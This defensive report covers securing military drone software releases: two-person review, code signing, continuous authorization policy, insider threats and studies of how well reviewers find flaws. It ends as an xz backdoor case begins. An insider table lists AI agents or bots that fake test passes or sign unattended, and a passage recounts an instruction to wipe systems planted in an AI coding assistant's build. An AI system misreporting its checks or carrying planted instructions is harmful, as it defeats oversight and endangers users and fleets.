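# Multi-party authorization, code signing and roots of trust for military software releases

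## How military software reaches a fleet and who could misuse the route

Military vehicles, weapons and drones depend on software, and armed forces now change that software long after the equipment enters service. A release pipeline consists of the people, machines and rules that turn source code (the text programmers write) into software on fielded equipment. Engineers call the automated part a CI/CD pipeline, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes integration as developers frequently merging their changes into one central store, where machines build and test them. Some pipelines also release each change to users automatically.

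*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction from the Pentagon, which its own recent documents call the Department of War. In force since September 8, 2026, it orders every part of the department to run secure, automated software pipelines and treat them as critical infrastructure. It also favors frequent releases. The pipelines need this protection because someone who gets a change through one may alter every drone in a fleet, rather than just one.

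Two controls provide most of the protection against misuse of the release route. Multi-party authorization is a technically enforced rule that an action needs approval from two or more separate parties. Code signing attaches a digital signature to each artifact (a file the pipeline produces for installation) so that a device can check who approved the file and that nobody has altered it. It is an open question whether these and the surrounding controls would stop one compromised insider, or one automated system with pipeline access, from sending software with unauthorized behavior to a fleet.

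### An example fleet

Suppose a force operates 2,000 armed drones of one type. That is a realistic size, since Soldier Systems (2026) carried a Pentagon announcement that one office had delivered over 1,300 one-way attack drones to US Central Command during the year. One software pipeline serves all 2,000 drones. Twelve developers can submit code to it, four people can approve a release, and five people each hold a share of the signing key, the secret number used to create signatures. Several of the five must take part to create a signature.

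These are assumed to be 21 different people. The count leaves out the administrators who maintain the pipeline's machines and the machines' own accounts, which also have access. It also covers only one pipeline. A real drone program would probably depend on more than one, because embedded systems, command-and-control systems and AI need different pipelines, according to Cloud.mil, a Pentagon website.

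### One update, from edit to installation

The drones currently land when they lose their radio link. A developer wants them to hold position until the link returns. She edits the source code on her own computer and submits the change to a repository, which keeps every past version and records who changed what. Submitting the change only creates a record of it.

Another developer then reads the change and approves or rejects it. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter on how Google engineers think about releases, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues classify this review as a form of multi-party authorization, because no individual can submit a change alone. They say the review has to be mandatory, since an attacker will skip an optional one, and the reviewer has to understand the change, or the process becomes rubber-stamping.

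Next, a build machine fetches the reviewed source, adds the libraries it depends on, and compiles everything into an artifact, here a firmware image for the drone's flight computer. If developers did this on their own workstations, an engineer might include unreviewed code by accident, or an intruder on the workstation might swap the artifact. A locked-down build machine removes both problems, but everyone then depends on that machine. The machine should also write provenance, a signed record of which source, tools and build machine produced the artifact. The Department of War instruction requires such records for all the software it covers, including firmware.

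After the build, the software goes through automated checks, then simulations, then perhaps flights on a range. Testing is the only step that supplies evidence about how the software behaves, but it covers only the situations the testers thought to try. Artifacts at this stage may carry signatures from a test key, which fielded drones should reject.

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST and the NSA, describes a typical workflow for releasing firmware. One or more approvers examine the code under the organization's policy and submit it with their approval. The signing system checks the package, the approvals and the accompanying data. If everything is in order, it uses the production key to add a signature that stays with the file wherever it goes. The organization probably keeps that key in a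 hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it.

The file may go from a central server to regional servers, then to bases and ground stations, sometimes crossing an air gap (a deliberate absence of any network connection) on removable media. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, count two parties in a direct handover (the producer and the recipient), three with a central registry, and four when mirrors or caches are added. They assume that mirrors, caches and air-gapped environments may be insecure. Distributing an update does not make it any more trustworthy, and in 2025 attackers targeted the distribution of "1001", firmware that Russian forces load onto commercial drones.

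Finally, the drone receives the file, checks its signature, installs the new software and restarts. This signature check is the last one before the new software runs and the only one that takes place on the drone.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A one-word artifact is enough to show how the drone's check works. The word determines what the drone does when it loses its link, and the approved word is HOLD.

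A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed size. A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adds them up, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. HOLD gives 8 + 15 + 12 + 4 = 39, so its hash is 6. Changing the word to LAND gives a sum of 31, so the hash becomes 31. This toy is weak because any anagram of HOLD also gives 6. A real function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and its designers intended that nobody could feasibly find two files with the same hash.

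A hash can show that a file has changed, but not who produced it. Kalu and Davis reject the idea that checksums (published hashes) could replace signatures, because whoever replaces the file can also publish a new hash next to it.

A signature ties the hash to a key holder. The signer has two matching numbers, a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may see. In a toy example of RSA, a widely used scheme, the signing key could be 7 and the public key 3, and both calculations would use remainders after division by 33.

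- To sign HOLD, the signer raises its hash to the power of the signing key: 6⁷ = 279,936, which leaves a remainder of 30. The signature is 30.
- To verify, the drone raises the signature to the power of the public key: 30³ = 27,000, which leaves 6. It also hashes the word it received and gets 6. The numbers match, so it installs the file.
- If an attacker sends LAND with the old signature, the drone gets 6 from the signature and 31 from the word, and it rejects the file.

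The arithmetic works because 33 is 3 × 11, and 7 × 3 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. For any such pair of exponents, raising a number to one power and then the other brings back the original. Anyone who can split 33 into its prime factors can work out the signing key from the public one, so real RSA keys use the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each.

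An attacker can still make his own key pair, sign LAND with it, and offer the drone his public key. A certificate prevents this by binding a public key to a named owner, usually with an expiry date and a list of permitted uses. A certification authority signs the certificate after confirming the owner's identity. The drone checks the certificate against a trust anchor, typically the authority's own public key, which the manufacturer stored on the drone in advance. The force can then replace a stolen signing key without changing the anchor. Firmware makers can also skip certificates and install the signer's public key directly. Cooper and colleagues warn that protecting the signing key is then paramount, because replacing it later is hard.

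### Three kinds of insider

An insider here means any person, stolen account or automated system that already has legitimate access to the pipeline. Spradlin and colleagues treat a malicious employee and an outsider with an employee's account as the same problem, since the pipeline receives the same commands either way. That is right for designing the pipeline's rules, but the two attackers differ in what they know and in how they could be caught.

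A malicious employee knows the code, the test schedule and which colleagues review changes quickly, and he can be patient. Login controls won't stop him because he is using his own valid account, but he normally has only one account and one role.

The outsider may have got in with a password, an access token, a cryptographic login key or a browser cookie, all of which NSA and CISA list in their scenario of stolen developer credentials. He probably understands the drone's software less well than its developers do, and he loses his access when the account's real owner notices. But he can take over more than one account. With two, he can write a change as one person and approve it as another, and the repository will record them as two different people.

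The automated system could be a build service, a bot that updates libraries, or an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as edit code or start a build. It may do harm because someone has taken control of it or fed it misleading input, or because it is faulty. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a draft from an industry framework for software supply chains, gives the example of a robot that may submit automatically generated files without review, which lets anyone who compromises the robot avoid review too. The draft also covers a person who controls a robot account with review rights as well as their own account, and so counts as two parties. The Department of War instruction classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*,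 a Pentagon playbook, adds that code from an agent has a different provenance from code written by a person, which complicates the records kept about it.

The table sets out what each could change if nothing else stood in the way.

| Step | Malicious employee | Outsider with a stolen account | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Submits harmful code that resembles an ordinary bug | Submits code under the owner's name | Submits code or swaps in a different library |
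| Review | Approves an accomplice's change | Approves his own change from a second account | Approves changes, if the rules count its vote |
| Build | As an administrator, alters tools or settings | Alters the build instructions | Adds code that appears in no source file |
| Test | Weakens the test that would expose the change | Alters the test settings or results | Records a pass for a test that never ran |
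| Approval and signing | Approves a bad release or contributes a key share to it | Requests a signature on a substituted file | Signs any file it receives, if it can use the key unattended |
| Distribution | Sends an outdated version to chosen units | Replaces the file on a server | Delivers a bad file to all 2,000 drones within hours |
| Installation | Loads software by hand during maintenance | Starts an installation through a maintenance login | Installs on the wrong drones or at the wrong time |

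Few insiders could reach every row of the table. A developer, one of 12 for the fleet, can reach the first two rows and perhaps the test files. An administrator of the build machine has less reason to touch the source code but more direct access to the finished artifact. Automated systems worry security engineers partly because a single service account often has access to several rows, and the push to automate more steps extends that access.

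### Unapproved software and approved software with hidden behavior

A fleet can go wrong in two ways that look identical from the ground. In one, a drone runs software that nobody approved. For example, an intruder replaces the file on a distribution server, and the drone installs it. SLSA calls the upload of an artifact that does not match the official source the most direct threat, because it is the easiest to carry out. Signatures protect well against this attack. The intruder has no signing key, so the replacement file fails the signature check and a fleet of 2,000 drones rejects it. This protection depends on nobody using the key without approval, because anyone who can use it can give unapproved software a valid signature.

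In the other failure, the approvers accept a release and the share holders sign it properly, but the software does something none of them knew about. A developer may have written code that misled the reviewer, or the behavior may have come from a third-party library. Something may also have changed the artifact during the build, after review and before signing, as happened at the software company SolarWinds.

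A signature does not help here, as the toy numbers show. Suppose the signers believe they are signing HOLD, but the build machine has given them LAND. They sign LAND's hash, 31, and get 4, the remainder when 31⁷ is divided by 33. Each drone computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 and so matches the hash of LAND. The drone uses only the file, the signature and the public key, so it cannot detect that the signers meant to approve HOLD. Cooper and colleagues claim only that a signature identifies who was in control of the code at the time of signing. They also list the signing of malicious code, through a mistake, an insider or an intrusion, among the threats to a signing system.

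Something similar happened to Amazon Q Developer, a commercial AI coding assistant, in July 2025. According to War on the Rocks, an attacker exploited a flaw in its build process and inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The altered version was distributed through the official marketplace for two days. The extension had over 964,000 installations. A syntax error in the attacker's text prevented the damage. Checking that a copy came from the official publisher would not have revealed the tampering, because the altered version did come from that publisher.

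Other controls therefore have to catch cases where people approve something they did not mean to approve. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* divides this task into source integrity and build integrity. Source integrity means that the source represents the producer's intent and went through the expected process, and build integrity means that the artifact was built from that source without modification. Machines can check much of build integrity. Source integrity is harder to check because machines cannot measure intent, so an earlier version of SLSA used approval from two authorized people as a substitute. This fails when the two collude, when one tricks the other, or when the second approves without reading. The current draft of SLSA lists all three as threats it does not address. It suggests that more reviewers, or more senior ones, would help against collusion, but with diminishing returns.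 In the example fleet, a developer who can fool his reviewer, the testers and the release approvers does not need to steal the signing key, because the holders of the key shares will sign his work.

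## Who has the authority to release military software

Several US officials share the authority to put new software on a fleet. For the example drones, a program manager plans the update, test organizations report on it, an authorizing official accepts the security risk of running it, and a commander's unit flies the updated drones. Pentagon policy increasingly lets updates go out without a new decision from the authorizing official.

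### The chain of decision

The program manager runs the drone's development and support. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, requires programs on the department's software pathway to release new capabilities at least once a year after the first release, and allows security fixes between those releases.

The authorizing official decides whether the security risk of operating the drone and its ground systems is acceptable. This is mainly a judgment about weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It largely excludes operational questions, such as whether a drone should land or hold position when it loses its radio link.

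U.S. Army authorizing officials do much of this work by setting rules that others apply. The *Army Development, Security, and Operations Configuration Management Framework* (2024) tells them to set the thresholds that software must meet in the pipeline. They must also make sure that a government security assessor conducts or reviews an impact analysis for each "security relevant" change. A security manager or security officer then determines whether the results call for a new authorization. The framework does not define "security relevant". If nobody labels the change from landing to holding position as security relevant, no impact analysis takes place and the authorizing official may never hear of it, which gives an insider good reason to make a harmful change look routine.

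Test organizations supply evidence for release decisions. Developmental testers look for design faults and check that the product meets its contract, while operational testers judge whether it works in realistic missions. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) involves testers early, to help define the first usable release and the testable criteria for fielding it. (DevSecOps combines development, security and operations in one process. The Pentagon used the name Department of Defense until 2025.) ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that under a 2026 policy the under secretary for research and engineering approves cyber test plans for select programs. The Department of War instruction on mission software gives testers no veto over an update. Other people use the testers' findings to make "risk-based fielding decisions."

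The commander whose unit flies the drones has the least defined role. The instruction calls for programs to involve users continuously and collect their feedback, but it does not require the receiving commander to accept a release. A commander can presumably ground the drones until an update suits the mission, but this control over the equipment gives the commander no way to know what is in the file.

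### One-time and continuous authorization

Under the traditional process, a team documents its system's security controls, assessors check them, and the authorizing official issues an authorization to operate (ATO), which covers the system as the assessors found it. According to the *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) from ATARC, a nonprofit that brings together officials and technology companies, a first authorization takes 6 to 36 months and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system.

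A continuous authorization covers the way an organization makes software, so each new version doesn't need its own decision. Suppose the drone program releases an update every week. Under a one-time authorization, somebody has to judge whether each update changes enough for the official to reconsider the decision. A continuous authorization lets the updates go out if they pass the pipeline's automated checks and any reviews built into it.

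The founding document is the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo that sets three conditions:

- The authorizing official must be able to watch the system's security controls on a dashboard, in as near to real time as feasible.
- The organization must be able to respond to attacks in real or near real time. Scanning and patching alone do not qualify.
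- The software must come from a pipeline that follows an approved design.

The authorizing official and the chief information security officer of the service or agency present the case for continuous authorization to the department's chief information security officer, who decides. The approval has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required security. The original authorization to operate (ATO) stays in place, so a system that loses its continuous status can revert to it.

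The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* details what assessors examine in three areas: platform, process and people. An applicant needs a current ATO with no "High" or "Very High" findings. It must describe what opens and closes each control gate (an automated check that can stop a release) and show the gates working. A qualified outside party must try to break into the development and operational environments within 90 days and then every year. To guard against insiders, the criteria call for separation of duties, minimal access rights for all personnel, and an insider-threat working group under senior leadership. None of these measures requires two people to approve each release.

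The criteria also cover the example fleet's situation, in which a software factory with its own authorization sends software to a weapon system that has a separate one. Their example is the Forge, a software factory whose products run on Navy ships. The two sides need an agreement for transferring software, which the drone program could use to insist on its own check before it accepts a release. However, the stated aim is to bring in the factory's products "seamlessly" through reciprocity, where one official accepts an assessment that another has already made.

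Continuous authorization was at first limited to advanced programs, but it is becoming the Department of War's general model. In September 2025 the department announced a successor to its older risk management process, which it criticized for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The new process aims for a "constant ATO (authorization to operate) posture".

### The Army's certified pipelines

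The Army has published some of the most specific rules on what an approved pipeline must do. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported on plans for two pilot pipelines in 2024, including one for Nett Warrior, a wearable system that shows soldiers where friendly forces are. On December 12, 2024, the Army's chief information officer signed memos that extended the approach to the whole service.

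Under the U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024), a review board must certify each pipeline. The memo lays down what happens to a release:

1. Before the build, the pipeline scans the source for security flaws and for passwords or keys left in it, and checks the integrity of the components it depends on.
2. The build itself takes place on a certified platform if the software is meant for operational use.
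3. The pipeline then lists every component, compares the list with known vulnerabilities, scans for malware and checks the configuration.
4. A developer requests authorization for the release. The pipeline must have a mechanism for review by a control assessor, who judges whether security measures work, and must enforce its thresholds automatically.
5. After deployment, records must connect each installed application to its authorization.

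This would stop a good deal of careless work and some attacks, but it would do less against an insider who understands it. The authorizing official can adjust the thresholds or delegate that power to the program's own information system security manager, so one person in the program may be able to relax the requirements for its software. The thresholds also rely on a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Code that makes a drone fly somewhere it shouldn't may contain no vulnerability, in which case it has no severity score to check against a threshold. The required search for malicious activity works from the list of components, so it is better suited to finding a tampered library than a few malicious lines in the program's own code.

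The memo sets no minimum number of approvers and does not require anyone to sign the finished artifact. It says that builds "should" be reproducible so that the Army can detect a compromised build platform, but it uses the stronger "must" for most other items.

More people take part in granting a continuous authorization than in approving the releases that follow. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), the system owner starts the request and the authorizing official submits it. The review board gives input, the Army's chief information security officer makes a recommendation, and the chief information officer approves or denies the request. This appears to conflict with the 2022 memo, which reserved approval for the department's chief information security officer, and the Army memo does not explain how the two fit together. Once the authorization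 exists, a release may need only a developer's request, passing scores and, for security-relevant changes, a control assessor's review. The authorizing official remains ultimately responsible for maintaining the conditions of the authorization, even in weeks when that official reviews no releases.

### What the 2026 instruction requires and leaves out

The Department of War instruction applies this thinking to the whole department. It treats each pipeline as critical infrastructure that needs its own authorization, monitoring and protection, in proportion to its effect on the mission. The instruction exempts software funded by research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use.

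The instruction's principles favor speed. Testing, security scanning, compliance checks and deployment should be continuous, "not final gates". Leaders should delegate decisions to the lowest practical level and trust teams to move fast while automated evidence shows whether they comply. Small teams should have authority over their own tools and workflows, and the department should remove handoffs that slow them down. Some handoffs exist to bring in a second person, but the instruction doesn't explain how to distinguish these from handoffs that are merely bureaucratic.

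In return for this freedom, it requires all software on the department's networks and systems to come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how its build was protected and how secure it is. The build process must generate provenance and a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody for the software and its components. Authorizing officials elsewhere in the department must accept this standard evidence instead of repeating the assessment. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but false evidence from one compromised factory could mislead several officials at once.

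The table sets out what the full text contains on the controls that matter most against an insider.

| Control | What the instruction contains |
|---|---|
| Approval of a release by two or more people | No rule |
| Custody and use of signing keys | No rule |
| Signed releases | A factor to consider when choosing third-party software |
| Reproducible builds | A factor to consider when choosing third-party software |
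| Provenance and chain of custody | Required for all covered software |
| Human approval of a code change | Explicit only for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions |
| Attacks by testers on the pipeline itself | Required, continuously or periodically |
| Independent government cyber tests | Required periodically |
| Security of shared software factories | At least "moderate" confidentiality and integrity |

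The two missing rules are central to the insider problem. In practice, a cryptographic chain of custody depends on signatures, and somebody has to hold the signing keys. The instruction does not specify who holds them or whether one administrator could use them alone. It leaves the evidence formats to a departmental website and cites many other policies, so stricter rules may apply to particular systems, as they do to nuclear weapons. A program that followed only this instruction could still let one person approve and sign an update for all 2,000 drones.

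The US government rates systems at three levels, of which "moderate" is the middle. That looks like a low minimum for factories that may build weapon software, although the instruction separately requires stronger protection for mission-critical functions.

### Software Fast Track and Project Gatekeeper

Two further programs aim to shorten approval for software that companies bring to the Pentagon. One of them, Software Fast Track, began with a memo in April 2025. Slides from July 2025 in the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) show assessment by a third party, followed by the department's approval and then continuous monitoring.

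Software Fast Track's progress is harder to establish. In mid-2025 MeriTalk reported that officials expected to draft a framework by the end of July. A summary of industry's responses followed in December. In July 2026 the Department of War's online library listed the program's founding memo and that summary, but no framework. The September instruction does not mention the program. Software Fast Track has probably influenced policy more than it has changed how releases are approved.

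GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes the three pillars of SWFT as common requirements, external assessment and automation with AI. In the article, Pentagon official George Lamb said the department would be "outsourcing the authority". That phrase may overstate the change, because the July slides still show the department approving software after the assessor has finished. The external assessors would check whether a company's practices follow a government standard for secure development, but a company with good practices can still employ someone who ships a bad release. Independence is also a problem, since only half of the responding organizations in the Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* had both internal and external audits. GovCIO Media & Research also reports that finding independent auditors with clearances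 for classified software is a bottleneck.

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, due to start on October 23, 2026, aims to be faster still. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that companies will submit code to an isolated environment for AI scanning, even before they have a contract. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to get a "green check mark from our pipeline" within minutes. Officials say the security requirements will stay the same. If a program manager later adopts the software, it will already have been vetted, but the value of that vetting depends heavily on what the scanner can recognize.

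### Whether faster release makes a fleet safer

Supporters of continuous authorization argue that slow approval is itself a security risk. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, Lamb complained that the department can produce patches within an hour but cannot get them into operations. Suppose an enemy learns to jam the 2,000 example drones through a software flaw. Waiting 30 days for approval of a finished fix would leave the fleet exposed for 60,000 drone-days, compared with 2,000 for a one-day wait.

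Other arguments also favor speed. According to the 2022 memo, the old process concentrated on obtaining an authorization and neglected monitoring afterward. Chiulli told Lawrence that without an official channel for vendors' code, he isn't sure how it reaches the Army at all. Frequent releases also tend to be smaller, and a reviewer has a better chance of spotting ten hostile lines among 200 than among 50,000.

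The opposing argument is that authorizing a pipeline once moves trust from each release to the people who run the pipeline. They maintain the gates that produce the evidence on the official's dashboard. An administrator who can alter a gate may also be able to alter the record that a release passed it. Outside testers and monitoring teams may catch this, but the tests are periodic, and the monitoring teams may notice only after the software is on the drones. The department can revoke a continuous authorization, which stops later releases but does not affect the one already installed. Fast release also helps the attacker, because a harmful change spreads as quickly as a fix.

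Neither the 2022 memo nor the evaluation criteria gives figures on intrusions or harmful releases under the two kinds of authorization, so the dispute rests on reasoning about how each would fail. On that basis, the argument for speed is strong for known flaws but weak for insider threats. The older process was also a weak control on insiders, because an authorizing official who reads security documents is unlikely to notice that a drone's code has LAND where it should have HOLD. It did delay releases, and it gave at least one person outside the development team the power to refuse them.

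A program can keep the second approver without the delay. The authorizing official could approve the pipeline once, on condition that someone outside the development team approves every release that changes how the drones fly or use weapons. With an approver on call, this might add an hour to an urgent fix, whereas a new authorization can take months. Current policy permits this, but neither the Army's pipeline memo nor the department's instruction requires it.

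## Requiring several people to approve a change

Since an attacker would skip an optional review, the drone program needs its machines to refuse any change that lacks the required approvals.

The standard US government advice is what NSA and CISA call the two-person rule: no developer should be able to check in code until another has reviewed and approved it. They point out that an attacker who steals one developer's credentials is then much less likely to get malicious code into the repository. They also want duties separated, since developers don't need to change the build environment and build engineers don't need to edit source code. The two-person rule covers only code entering the repository, so a program needs further rules for building, signing and release.

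### How machines enforce the rule

A repository can hold several parallel versions of the code, called branches. Suppose every release for the 2,000 drones comes from one branch. An administrator can protect that branch so that the server rejects direct edits and accepts a change only after a set number of approvals. The widely used code-hosting services GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all offer this, according to Spradlin and colleagues.

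Each approval has to apply to one exact version. Otherwise an insider could get approval for a harmless change and then swap in a harmful one. Git, the most common system for tracking source code, identifies each version by a cryptographic hash that covers the whole source tree. In the toy arithmetic used earlier, a reviewer approves HOLD and the server stores the approval with HOLD's hash, 6. If the author then replaces HOLD with LAND, the hash becomes 31, and the server finds no approval for 31. Some platforms cancel old approvals after a new edit only if an administrator has turned that option on.

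The server must also stop people from approving their own work. Suppose one developer opens a change, and a colleague adds ten lines to it and then approves it. A rule that only blocks approval by the person who opened the change would count the colleague's approval, although nobody else has looked at those ten lines. A better rule treats everyone who contributed to a change as its author.

Who picks the reviewer also matters. If the author of a change picks, a developer with one accomplice can always pick the accomplice. If the server instead picks at random from the other 11 developers, it picks the accomplice about 9% of the time. Requiring two reviewers ensures that at least one is not the accomplice. The same figures apply to an outsider who has stolen two accounts.

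These controls protect only the source code, so someone who can put a file directly into the release route bypasses them all. Spradlin and colleagues therefore recommend checking the artifact at a choke point that every deployment must pass through. For the drones, the natural choke point is the signing system. Before the key holders contribute their shares (an arrangement called threshold signing), the system should use the artifact's provenance to trace it to its source version and confirm that this version has the required approvals.

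### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has the best-documented large system of this kind. Its Borg software assigns programs to the company's servers. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week (a container is a program packaged with what it needs to run). A check called Binary Authorization for Borg controls which containers may start.

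Google describes the process in a document last updated in May 2024:

1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, and the owners of the affected system must approve it too.
2. An isolated build system compiles the code and signs a provenance record.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program as part of a particular service.
4. Borg's central controller checks the program against that service's policy. By default, the code must be traceable to readable source and must come from the official repository. Its settings must have gone through the same review process.
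5. If the program passes, the controller issues a certificate that the program uses to identify itself to other services. If it fails, Borg does not start it.

The check applies even to people authorized to deploy software for that service, so an engineer who runs the service cannot quietly deploy a private version of its code. A separate process checks running programs at least once a day, in case the policy has changed or someone used an emergency override.

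Google acknowledges several gaps in the system. The default policy confirms that code was submitted to the repository, which the company says "generally implies" a review. Google often lacks the same review controls for outside developers' changes to open-source code. Services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies, and a few services opt out of the check at deployment. Some machine-learning code changes too often for human review before each deployment, so Google relies on other controls for it.

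Lees and Chuvakin write that when Google introduced the system, it initially only monitored violations, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually starts blocking violations almost immediately.

Neither account gives the number of malicious changes the system has stopped. The case shows that a very large organization can enforce approvals by machine and still get its work done, but it is weak evidence that such approvals catch saboteurs. Google can also find a bad program the next day and shut it down. The drone force may not have that chance, because a drone may already have flown with the bad software or be out of contact.

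### Emergency bypasses and the power to edit the rules

Google's engineers can override the deployment check in an emergency, but they have to give a reason. The system logs the request with a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. Spradlin and colleagues call such an override a breakglass mechanism. They say that every use must trigger an alarm and a quick audit, and that uses should be rare, because a malicious override is hard to spot among many legitimate ones.

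They also describe a less obvious bypass. Some systems let a deployment proceed when the service that checks approvals is unavailable, so that an outage doesn't stop all work. An insider who can take that service offline can then bypass approval without requesting an override.

An emergency route that relies on an alarm and a later audit suits a data center, where most bad deployments can be reversed, but it suits armed drones much less well. Suppose an update reaches 500 drones an hour in a fleet of 2,000, and the security staff need two hours to react to the alarm. Half the fleet would have the software by then. A safer emergency route would skip some slow tests, or allow a return to a previously approved version, but would still require two people to approve the release.

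The power to edit the approval rules is more dangerous than an official override because its use may not raise an alarm. An administrator could lower the required number of approvals from two to zero, add a change, and restore the setting. Google addresses this by treating each service's policy as code, so changing the policy also requires a review. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the list of parties whose approvals count, and the signed approvals in separate projects so that different people can control each one.

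Administrators may also be able to bypass approval by changing the pipeline's settings directly or logging in to the machine that runs it. Spradlin and colleagues advise listing every such path and finding a way to close it, which they call the most challenging part of automating a pipeline securely. An administrator who can create user accounts could also create a fake second approver. NSA and CISA recommend regularly auditing administrators' accounts, checking that new accounts are legitimate, and logging who committed, reviewed and deployed each change. The drone program should keep that log where the pipeline's administrators cannot edit it.

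Somebody still has to administer the server that enforces the approval rules. The program can require two administrators for the most sensitive actions, but it cannot remove the need to trust a small group.

### The nuclear Two-Person Concept

US nuclear forces apply a stricter form of paired control. The Air Force's current rules are in chapter 5 of its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), as amended in April 2022. In February, Spangdahlem Air Base's instruction *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026) required safety staff to ensure compliance with that chapter, so it was still in force this year.

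The Air Force designates no-lone zones, where nobody may be in a position to tamper alone with a weapon or a critical component. Each member of a two-person team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A member who sees such an act must step in at once. A guard who knows nothing about missile maintenance therefore cannot serve as the second person when a technician works on a missile.

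Ordinary code review falls short of this standard in several ways:

| Two-Person Concept | Typical code review |
|---|---|
| Both people must be able to detect a wrong act in the task | The reviewer must have a different account from the author |
| Training before the work starts and every 15 months, with a closed-book test and a pass mark of 80% | Usually no test of whether the reviewer can spot sabotage |
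| Both people hold certification under a personnel reliability program | Vetting depends on the employer |
| The pair normally keep each other in view during the task | The reviewer sees the result after the author has finished |
| A chance to tamper alone counts as a violation, even if nothing happened | An unreviewed change may leave only a log entry |

The Air Force also limits who may form a pair. Two people who both have only interim certification cannot work as a team, and the people controlling entry to a zone cannot pair with anyone inside it. A software program could copy both rules by preventing two new developers from approving each other's changes and by not counting the approval system's administrators as approvers.

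The Air Force permits a deviation when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and requires a report afterward. War plan exercises do not qualify as emergencies. Software teams could use a similarly narrow definition, since a missed deadline can feel like an emergency.

The U.S. Air Force also claims less for pairing than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), since replaced, described the concept as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The current text aims to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such an act, which is probably a more accurate description.

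A code reviewer could meet most of these requirements with enough training and vetting, but detection is the difficult one. Nuclear technicians must carry out safety procedures exactly as written, so the second person can compare each action with the checklist. There is no such checklist for new code, so a reviewer has to work out what the code will do and whether anyone wanted that. A line that makes a drone land may look as ordinary as one that makes it hold position.

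### How often reviewers find flaws

Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss flaws, even those of well-known types. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

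*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers had planted one of two security flaws in the change. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user's input runs as a database command. The other failed to check a number, so a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative value.

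Participants found the textbook flaw much more easily. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let them look again. Some who had missed it then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still could not. The result for the unchecked number is more worrying for a drone program, because sabotage of flight behavior probably wouldn't resemble a textbook attack either.

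Reviewers miss vulnerabilities partly because they aren't looking for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a change with two planted vulnerabilities (an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method). One group received no special instructions, a second was told to look for security problems, and two more were told the same and also given checklists. Telling participants to look for security problems made them eight times more likely to detect the vulnerabilities. The checklists added no significant benefit, even the one tailored to the flaws in that change.

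That improvement takes little effort, and the drone program should use it. The program could ask reviewers to look specifically for ways a change might make a drone fly or fire when it shouldn't. The effect may fade if every change comes with the same request, since the participants saw it only once.

Records from real projects are more encouraging, although they measure something different. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language. Reviewers had raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. Reviewers can therefore notice many kinds of problem, but the comments don't include problems that everyone missed. Braz and colleagues (2021) also cite two other studies. One, of more than 3,000 open-source projects, concluded that code review reduces security bugs.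 The other found that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned potential security flaws.

None of this research measures how often reviewers catch a colleague who is trying to deceive them. The participants in the experiments were reading unfamiliar code with little at stake, so a drone team that knows its own software might do better. But the planted flaws imitated honest mistakes, and an insider can study what his reviewers usually check and put the harmful lines elsewhere. Reviewers could well catch deliberate sabotage less often than they caught these planted flaws.

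### The xz case

In 2024 an insider who had earned his approval rights nearly placed a backdoor in a large share of the world's Linux servers. The target was xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. One volunteer had done most of its maintenance for years.

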